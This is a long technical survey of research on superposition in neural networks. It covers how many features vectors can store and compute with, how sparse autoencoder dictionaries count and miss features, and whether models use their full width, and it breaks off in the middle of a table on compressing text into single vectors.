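The encoder of a sparse autoencoder reads features from a vector in one step. If models pack features too densely for this to work well, a method that takes several steps should recover more of them. Vompa compared an ordinary encoder with matching pursuit, which finds the strongest feature, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats the search on the remainder. Both used up to 32 active entries.

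Replacing internal states of the language model Qwen3-4B with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100, while using matching pursuit's reconstructions raised it by 0.041. Another multi-step method, which repeatedly corrects all its estimates together, raised the loss by 0.098 to 0.132, so taking more steps doesn't always help. On the image model CLIP, both multi-step methods explained about 76% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary autoencoder. Each method learned its own dictionary, so some of these differences may come from the dictionaries rather than from how each method reads features.

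A transformer might also read its own vectors in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such procedures over successive layers, but it is unknown whether language models do so.

### Estimating capacity from token vectors

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to estimate how many directions are available in actual models. Guha computed the cosine similarity between every pair of token rows in the vocabulary table, then set ε, the overlap allowed between unrelated directions, to the mean of these similarities plus two standard deviations. Pairs above this threshold are supposed to be mostly related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats".

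Of the 45 models, 14 had an ε above 0.2, often because their average similarity was far above zero. Nearly all of these 14 use the same matrix for the vocabulary table and the output head. The other 31 had an ε of at most about 0.1, and Guha estimated a capacity only for them.

The usual formula, based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, allows e^(dε²/C) directions, where C is a constant. For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, it allows only 8 directions with the proven constant and 277 with one that Guha fitted to random vectors. The model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs directions much more efficiently than chance does. To measure what is possible, Guha used gradient descent to spread out sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, minimizing their largest overlap, and found that a different formula fitted the results:

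number of directions = d · e^(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

This reduced the average error from about 975% to 8%. A version with four fitted constants reduced it to 5%, and Guha used that version for the final estimates. These range from about 460,000 directions for Phi 2 to 120 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, except for an outlier of 8 × 10^15 for Llama 2 70B. The estimate for Llama 2 7B is about 40 million.

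The argument is wrong because the formulas limit the *largest* overlap between any two directions, whereas the threshold rule sets ε above most of the overlaps but leaves millions of pairs over it. For example, the overlaps among 32,000 random directions at a width of 4,096 have a standard deviation of 1/64, so the rule gives an ε of 0.031. At that ε, the usual formula with Guha's fitted constant allows fewer than four directions, although there are 32,000. The mismatch for Llama 2 7B is therefore not evidence of efficient packing. Its ε is twice the random value, so by this measure its rows overlap more than random directions would.

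Guha also found that wider models tend to have a smaller ε. Random directions overlap less as width increases too, so the trend doesn't require Guha's suggested explanation, that stability may take priority over capacity in wider models.

The estimates are also very sensitive to the formula. For Llama 2 7B, the version with one constant gives about 2.2 billion directions instead of 40 million, although both fit the data well. The results differ because Guha fitted both versions to at most 32,000 vectors and then extrapolated to many millions. Guha accepts that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. The estimates also assume that features tolerate the same overlap as token vectors, which nobody has tested.

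### From distinguishable directions to usable features

Even if Llama 2 7B had 40 million directions with no overlap above 0.0645, a threshold of one half would guarantee correct readings only when at most seven features were active, since eight could add 0.52 to an absent feature's reading. Typical inputs would allow more active features, but the average squared overlap of so many directions can't be much below 1/d, however they are arranged. With 100 active features, the noise would again be about 0.156, which would produce around 27,000 false positives per input.

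The number of usable features therefore depends on how many are active. With random directions, a width of 4,096 and a threshold of one half, a reader can keep the average number of false positives below one for

- about two trillion features if 20 are active,
- about 330,000 if 50 are active, and
- about 1,500 if 100 are active.

The last number is smaller than the width, so 4,096 perpendicular directions would be better because they don't interfere. We can't tell which of these cases a model is in by counting nearly perpendicular directions.

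A readable feature also has no effect unless later weights read it. Garg and colleagues note that each neuron in the next layer applies only one probe, so a layer with 16,384 neurons can't read millions of features individually.

### Counting messages at finite precision

The most generous limit ignores the reader's method and counts only how many different vectors there are. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and a reader can distinguish values that are at least δ apart, then d coordinates can carry at most

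(1 + 2R/δ)^d

different messages, as Shi and colleagues explain. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, each coordinate has 201 distinguishable values, or about 7.7 bits, and 4,096 coordinates have about 31,000 bits. Naming 100 active features out of a million takes only 1,468 bits, so about 190 coordinates would be enough. Sparse optimization needs around ten times as many, and dot products with the best threshold need 36 times as many.

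If precision is unlimited, a vector of any width can carry any number of messages. One coordinate could record a million on-off features as the digits of a single number, but the slightest noise would erase most of them. A less extreme code could use 200 coordinates to list the index and value of each of the 100 active features. Vompa notes that a small error in an index would make it refer to a completely different feature. When features are directions, the same small error changes every reading only slightly.

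## How many features can a network compute with?

Storing a feature takes only a direction, but a network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. Suppose one feature is present when the previous word is "New" and another when the current word is "York". To recognize the city's name, a layer has to produce a third feature that is present only when both are. This operation is logical AND, the usual test case in the theory of computing with shared neurons.

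One neuron can compute the AND of two features. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, so computing every AND this way would take 499,500 neurons. Storing the results would take far fewer, because few of them are 1 at the same time and any nearly perpendicular directions can represent them. To compute the results, the network also needs room in its weights to record which two features each output depends on.

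### Counting the tasks

Adler and Shavit (2024) turned this into a bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network that computes the ANDs of n different pairs of input features and outputs them in a specified order. The order matters because later layers use it to match each output to its pair. There are n! possible orders, so one architecture has to handle n! tasks, with only its weights changing from task to task.

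1. Test the network on n inputs, each containing just the two features of one pair. Only one output should be 1 each time, so the results reveal the order.
2. Networks with the same weights give the same results, so each task needs different weights.
3. With b bits there are only 2^b possible settings of the weights. To have one for each task, b must be at least log₂(n!), which is of order n log n.
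4. A layer that turns d numbers into d numbers has d² weights. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, d must be at least of order √(n log n).

Conversely, an architecture of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, which is about 1.4 million for d = 4,096, ignoring constants. The constants depend mainly on the precision of the weights. A single matrix of this size could specify the ordering of about 12 million outputs at 16 bits per weight, or about 900,000 at one bit. By comparison, a simple threshold can read about two trillion stored features at the same width if 20 are active.

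Allowing mistakes doesn't lower the minimum number of bits much. Suppose the network may fail on 10% of the test inputs. We can restrict the family to orders that differ from each other on more than 20% of the inputs, so that even flawed results are closest to the right order. For a million outputs, the minimum falls from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million. Ignoring the order saves more. A network without errors needs at least 5.6 million bits to choose a million ANDs from the 50 million pairs of 10,000 features.

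Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with order √n log n neurons. For input features that appear in few ANDs, it assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to all of them. Each neuron in the set computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The sets overlap, but later steps average over each set and remove the remaining noise. The network makes no errors if at most two input features are active. For k active features, the construction grows by a factor of order k · 2^k · log m, where m is the number of input features. With 20 active features, k · 2^k alone is about 21 million.

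### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, so it doesn't limit a network built for one task. For example, a single rule describes a million ANDs if the first output is the AND of features 1 and 2, the second is the AND of features 3 and 4, and so on. The bound on width also assumes a fixed number of layers, and a deeper network has more weights to encode its task.

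A trained language model computes only one function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest a possible extension. If training the same architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text always gave sufficiently different functions, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits for a text of r words. A text of 10^13 words would require about 4 × 10^14 bits, or more than 25 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Current models trained on that much text are far smaller, so many of the shuffled texts must lead to nearly the same function.

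The bound matters to the case for short codes because it applies to a network's weights, not its vectors. A shorter code for a layer's outputs wouldn't remove the need to specify which features the layer combines. Adler and Shavit therefore see a limit on how far anyone can compress a model without losing abilities, although Shi and colleagues point out that applying this limit to a real model would first require showing that its tasks satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

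### Neurons with random connections

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how to compute the AND of every pair of m features using shared neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of two features, we average the activations of the neurons connected to both.

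Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron has a 5% chance of being connected to any given feature. For any two features A and B, about 25 neurons are connected to both. If only A and B are present, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If A, C and D are present but B is absent, only the neurons also connected to C or D are active, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold of one half usually separates these cases, so 10,000 neurons can compute the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs of features. This works only if few features are present at once, because if A is present with 20 features other than B, the average is again about 1.

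Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough when the number of active features is fixed and an error of ε is permitted. This width grows very slowly with m, but it is large at realistic sizes. With a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion, while using one neuron for each pair of features would take about 500 billion. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the width is of order √m/ε², ignoring further powers of log m.

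To keep small errors from building up over many layers, Hänni and colleagues alternate the AND layers with layers that push each feature's value back towards 0 or 1. They conclude that a deep network of width d can imitate logical circuits with about d^1.5 features per layer on nearly all sparse inputs.

The single-layer result is compatible with Adler and Shavit's, although it uses a much smaller width. With m features there are about m²/2 pairs, so a width of order √m is only about the fourth root of the number of ANDs, whereas Adler and Shavit require more than the square root. Both results can hold because computing all pairs is a single task, so m alone determines what the weights must compute. The readout selects a particular AND, and its size isn't counted in the width. In the example above, the readouts are 499,500 lists of 10,000 numbers each, though most of those numbers are zero.

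Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable. To see why, suppose each weight is 1 or −1 at random and there is no bias. If only A is present, about half of the neurons output 1, whatever their weights for B. If A and B are both present, neurons with two positive weights output 2 and all others output 0. A probe can add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. The result is close to zero unless both features are present.

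### Fifty neurons for a hundred features

Training may not find such solutions, and the first apparent example of it doing so was misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features x with values between −1 and 1. An obvious solution is to give 50 features one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than that, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

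Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a direct connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Since the directions overlapped slightly, each output also received small amounts of the other features. The neurons therefore had to fit

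ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all 100 values and M is a matrix of small unwanted mixing terms. A network can lower its loss by fitting part of Mx without computing any additional ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing term M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss returned to that of the obvious solution. Increasing the size of M improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M was strongest. A solution built from M alone beat the obvious one but didn't match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

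Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the direct connection and made the target exactly ReLU(x). (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) With the usual squared error, the network learned only 50 of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

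A calculation shows why the exponent can matter. Suppose a network can either get one feature exactly right and ignore another, missing it by 1, or share between the two and miss both by 0.8. Ignoring a feature gives the lower sum of squared errors (1 versus 1.28), but sharing gives the lower sum of fourth powers (0.82 versus 1). In the experiments, every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8 led to sharing.

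The network trained on fourth powers encoded each feature with five to seven neurons, and 10 to 12 features shared each neuron. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its code averaged 0.34, and those to the other neurons averaged −0.02. When the researchers moved the activity produced by one feature to another feature's neurons, the strongest output always changed to the other feature. The network's loss was about 1/28 of the loss from ignoring half the features. The overlapping codes still caused interference, which the network limited by making its outputs about 19% too small.

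It hardly mattered which neurons belonged to which feature. The researchers built networks from random five-neuron codes, using one value for weights inside a code, another for weights outside it, and a third to scale the output. After they rearranged the codes to reduce overlaps, the loss was only 12% higher than in the trained network. There are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so there are many ways to assign codes to 100 features. A network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

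Language models don't train on fourth powers, which limits what this result implies about them. *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar codes in a network trained with a loss that compares probabilities, which is closer to how language models are trained. The network received a few tokens and had to assign them equal probability and every other token zero. It learned a random-looking set of neurons for each token, and a token received the highest score only if the input had activated its whole set. Occasionally the input tokens' sets together included every neuron in another token's set, so that token also received a share of the probability. A Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set of items, makes the same kind of error. Gibson notes that results from such a small network are not direct evidence about large models.

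### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for codes in networks trained on logical formulas. One network, with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output, had to report whether both inputs were true in at least one of eight pairs. When the researchers sorted the weights by pair and kept only the neurons that raised the output, they found that the two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights. For instance, inputs 3 and 11 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 both had positive weights to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14.

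A single neuron cannot identify a pair. Neuron 4, for example, belonged to the codes of four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 were not partners, but they had two of the code neurons in common, so they weakly activated the output. Other neurons corrected for this by lowering the output. Their weights for the two partners in a pair had opposite signs, so they were active when an input appeared without its partner.

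The researchers could recover the formula without running the network. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most with its own. In networks that had learned their formulas well, this found nearly all the pairs. This is a stronger result than reading a feature with a probe, because the weights show which inputs the network combines.

Adler and colleagues then tested harder formulas, with groups of four inputs, on networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Neurons with positive weights for a whole group were more common than chance, as the theory of codes predicts. Errors began to accumulate once there were about as many groups as neurons, when each group had fewer than about two such neurons on average. The networks seemed to have no alternative method when the codes no longer fitted. They used overlapping codes but did not reliably compute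 more groups than they had neurons. The first network had also used overlapping codes, even though its 16 neurons were enough to give each of its eight pairs its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than codes that don't overlap, but they have not proved this.

### Do networks learn compositional codes by themselves?

In these experiments, training alone produced short lists of neurons from a shared set, a structure that codebook methods impose by design. This supports the idea that networks can learn compositional codes by themselves. But these codes differ from the ones used for vocabulary tables, where "dog" and "dogs" share parts because they are similar. In the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a shared neuron only causes interference, and random lists work almost as well as learned ones. In the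 networks of Adler and colleagues, two inputs share a list because the network combines them.

The codes also don't replace the numbers in the vectors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has to identify a feature and output its value, and the strength of the neurons' activity encodes that value.

Some networks don't learn short lists. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 features, three of which were active at a time. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every feature, typically either 0.1 or −0.25, and contributed to every AND, whereas the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues would connect each neuron to only a few features. For each AND, the readout added the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features matched and subtracted the outputs of those whose weights differed, much as in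 a layer with random weights.

Newgas calculated, with some approximations, that this dense solution has less noise than the sparse one when few features are active, because each AND averages over more neurons. Training also included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many neurons. The network didn't give each AND its own neuron even when it had enough neurons to do so. When Newgas left the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout, the readouts formed a similar pattern, which means much of this solution was available before the first layer was trained.

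## How many features have been found in trained models?

When researchers report that they found millions of features in a language model, the number is usually the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which they choose before training the autoencoder. Some latents never become active, some repeat others, and some of the model's features have no latent, so the true number could be lower or much higher.

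### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on internal states from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They called a latent dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

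The often-quoted figure of 34 million features therefore includes about 22 million latents that never activated in this test. Some of these may represent things that are rare. A latent for something that occurs once in 30 million tokens has a 72% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

Templeton and colleagues chose their dictionary sizes based on their computing budget. The compute needed for training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and they looked for the combination that gave the lowest loss at each budget. The best number of latents rose with the budget and showed no sign of levelling off. Other researchers use a simpler rule. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents per dimension, which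 gave 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. Using 64 per dimension would have doubled both totals. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 10 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of these dictionary sizes is an estimate of how many features the model has.

### Which concepts have a latent

A better test is to take a list of known concepts and check which have a latent. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

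How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it has a latent. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. This held for all three dictionaries, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

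That is 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If each latent also needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow 83-fold too, and the computation must grow by 83 squared, or nearly 7,000 times. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the model's features. Finding the rest with their method, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model did.

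The test may overstate how much is missing, because a concept can appear in the reconstruction without having its own latent. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State are together enough to identify New York City, so the pair works as a compositional code for the city. The dictionary can't show whether the model itself has a separate feature for New York City.

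### What the unexplained error may contain

Up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's internal states remained unexplained. Researchers call such leftover error "dark matter", and Shi and colleagues list it among the known failures of these methods. The amount of leftover error is only loosely related to the number of missing features.

Part of the error comes from the penalty on activity. Suppose a state consists of one feature with value 1, and a latent has exactly the right direction. The autoencoder chooses the activation f that minimises

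(1 − f)² + λf

which is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent reports 0.9 instead of 1, and 1% of the state's squared length stays unexplained although no feature is missing.

Conversely, a dictionary can miss most features and still have a small error. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and set the number of active latents correctly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

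In these data, the most common 9% of features produced about 59% of all activity, while the rarer half produced 0.7%. Finding the rarer half therefore barely reduces an autoencoder's error, and a researcher who looks only at the error would not notice that 1,600 features were missing.

The same experiment shows that the number of latents can equal the true number of features even when few latents match a feature. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance with 3,200 latents, the true number of features. But only three of the features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The other latents helped with reconstruction but were not features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents, recovered 99.9% of the features in this case, so the failure depends on the method and not only on the data. Real features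 also occur together in patterns that these data lacked.

### Latents that take over another's work

Features also go missing because of absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a general latent for words that start with "L", which may not activate on "lion" when there is also a specific latent for that token.

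The activity penalty favours this for the same reason it favours one latent for a blue square over separate latents for colour and shape. A "lion" latent that points halfway between the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" can rebuild the state alone, with less total activity than two latents would need. The general latent now has an exception that is missing from its description. If the dictionary grew until every common word starting with "L" had such a latent, the general one would no longer be needed and could disappear, even though the model still used the feature.

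Other effects raise the count. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, an example of feature splitting. Curved features can also take up many latents each, and the same concept can appear twice if a model stores it separately for the current and the previous word. Sonnet's largest dictionary still had no latents for about 40% of London's boroughs. Overcounts and omissions like these don't cancel in any predictable way.

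### Different starting points, different latents

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries, so neither dictionary is a definitive list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They matched each latent in the first dictionary with one in the second, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% were shared. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

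Additional training runs keep producing new latents. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine contained more than 100,000 latents that appeared in only one dictionary, three times as many as a single dictionary could hold. Many of these had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they are not all noise.

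Agreement between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more active latents, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an activity penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Yet TopK recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so agreement between seeds may be a poor guide to which design finds the right features.

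High agreement can also be an artefact of shared initialisation. Two dictionaries of random directions agree perfectly if they start from the same seed and never change. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that an earlier design, the archetypal autoencoder, was stable because every run started with the same weights. The paper also presents a method that makes independently trained dictionaries more alike.

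Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it, because many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

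The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and they more often responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. But the unstable latents of one run together covered nearly the same part of the space as those of another, even when no two individual latents matched, so they were not random.

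A small example shows how this can happen. One dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another has latents along

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The latents in the second dictionary are also perpendicular and span the same space, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the first, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. If nothing in the data favours one set of axes, only the three-dimensional space is reproducible, not the three "features" used to describe it.

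### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

The best evidence for a definite list of features comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied values, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for sparse combinations to be recoverable. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the list is unique in the sense that no other dictionary can describe all the vectors with fewer than K active entries, and any shorter dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K.

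The second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. Under suitable conditions, the best small dictionary contains the most common features rather than new mixtures of features. For example, even for someone who has always seen trees next to sidewalks, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better than a single word for the pair, because describing a tree elsewhere would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

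Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096, or roughly 2,900, had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59% of their latents. The components found by principal component analysis, which are the directions of greatest variation, usually had no overlap between kinds of text and never more than 15%.

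They also examined hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. In some cases a broad latent disappeared as the dictionary grew, as happens in feature splitting, but reappeared alongside the narrower latents in still larger dictionaries. This is evidence that larger dictionaries do more than divide features more finely.

These results support the idea that common features are real and can be found, at least in embedding models, but they don't show how many features there are in total. The researchers expect the full list to be very long, and the theory predicts that each larger dictionary will reveal more of it. The proof also assumes a richer set of combinations than real text may contain, and the number of active latents has to suit the data.

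### Dictionaries with random parts

To find out how much standard tests reveal about a dictionary, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some of their parts fixed at random values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, these near-random dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

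| Test | Ordinary | Near-random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the country the model associates with Paris from France to Japan, and check that the model still associates Paris with the French language.

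A "near-random" latent can still learn part of a feature's direction. Suppose a latent starts along a direction s that is perpendicular to a feature's direction a. It can move to 0.8s + 0.6a, which has a similarity of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the feature. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn. The high scores in the table could therefore come from latents that had learned something about real features.

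Stricter versions are more informative. When the researchers fixed the decoder directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But a single latent still identified concepts as well as one in an ordinary dictionary, and at one setting both had an accuracy of 0.70. This makes sense because that test uses only the activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was trained normally.

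With the encoder fixed instead, each latent responded to a random direction, and training could adjust only its threshold and its output. Accuracy was still 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so random directions had three quarters of the ordinary dictionary's advantage over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. About 30% of these latents also had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

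So good scores on these tests can't establish how many latents in a dictionary are features of the model. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail. The gaps in reconstruction and editing suggest that ordinary training finds better directions than chance would.

### An effective number of features

Instead of counting every latent equally, one can weight latents by how much they are used. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The effective number of features is

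F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

H is the entropy of the shares. If four latents each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.21 and F is 3.36. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat.

Rare latents have little effect on F. If four latents share 99% of the activity equally and another 1,000 share the remaining 1%, F is only about 4.5. This makes the measure less sensitive to noise, but it also hides the rare features that dictionaries already tend to miss. Splitting a latent still raises F. If the largest latent in the second example splits into two with a share of 1/4 each, F rises from 3.36 to 4.76, although the model hasn't changed.

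F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the latents. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, but four features need four perpendicular directions to avoid all interference, even if some are seldom active.

They applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a language model of width 512, using existing dictionaries of 32,768 latents. The effective number of features was highest in the second MLP layer, where about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper gives this number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, which would be about 11 or 20 features per dimension. Effective numbers were generally highest in MLPs and lowest in attention layers. In small networks that sort or reverse short sequences, where nearly every feature is active on every input, the measure gave 10 and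 12 effective features.

The result depends on how the autoencoder was trained. On an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ, the strength of the activity penalty, was at least 0.1. With λ at 0.01, F kept rising at every size tested. With λ at 10, most features vanished. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count. In one such comparison, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced F by up to half.

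### Latents whose removal matters

None of these counts shows how many features a model uses. To test whether a model uses a latent, researchers set it to zero (ablation) and observe how the model's predictions change.

Templeton and colleagues did this with a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Of the two latents that most affected whether the model predicted "sad" or "happy", one responds to people who want time to themselves and the other to sadness. When latents were ranked by how active they were, leaving out those that respond to the start of any text, the latent for wanting to be alone again came first, but the next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Those latents were easy to interpret but were less useful for explaining why the model predicted "sad".

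Researchers also tested latents by setting them to extreme values. When they raised a latent for programming errors to three times its usual maximum, the model predicted an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These results show that later layers respond to the latent's direction, but they are weaker evidence of what the model does with ordinary text, because such values never occur naturally.

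Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and, for comparison, sets of unstable latents four times as large, to make up for the unstable ones' lower activity. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. They also pooled latents from several runs and built a dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Latents that appear in only one run can therefore greatly inflate a feature count while adding little to what a dictionary explains.

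A model may use a feature even if removing it has little effect. If two latents both indicate that a text is in French and either is enough for the later layers, removing one changes nothing, but removing both might change the language of the answer. The number of latents that matter also depends on which texts are tested and how large a change has to be to count.

Ablation is slow as well, because the model must run once for every active latent at every position. With 300 active latents per token, a prompt of 20 tokens takes up to 6,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues often used a faster estimate, which multiplies a latent's activation by the slope of the output along its direction. In their examples, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects measured by ablation. The method could make it practical to survey millions of latents, but it assumes that the output changes linearly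 as the latent goes to zero.

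## Does a model use the full width of its vectors?

The answer depends on what counts as use. A vector may be able to carry far more information than it normally does, and a model may need a coordinate without needing its exact value. Intrinsic dimensions near 20 suggest that much of the width is unused, but they don't measure what a model would lose without it. Other experiments test this more directly by filling a vector with text, using it for search, shortening or rounding it, and comparing models of different widths.

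### Storing a text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for single input vectors from which a language model could reproduce whole texts. For each text, they placed one extra vector in front of it and used gradient descent to adjust only that vector, not the model's weights, until the model predicted the text. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens, given the vector and the correct earlier tokens.

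A vector with d coordinates of 16 bits each can specify at most 16d / log₂V arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of size V. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, this bound is about 3,860 tokens.

| Model | Width | Longest text from books (tokens) | Longest text of random words (tokens) | Share of the bound used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 9% |
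| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 22% |
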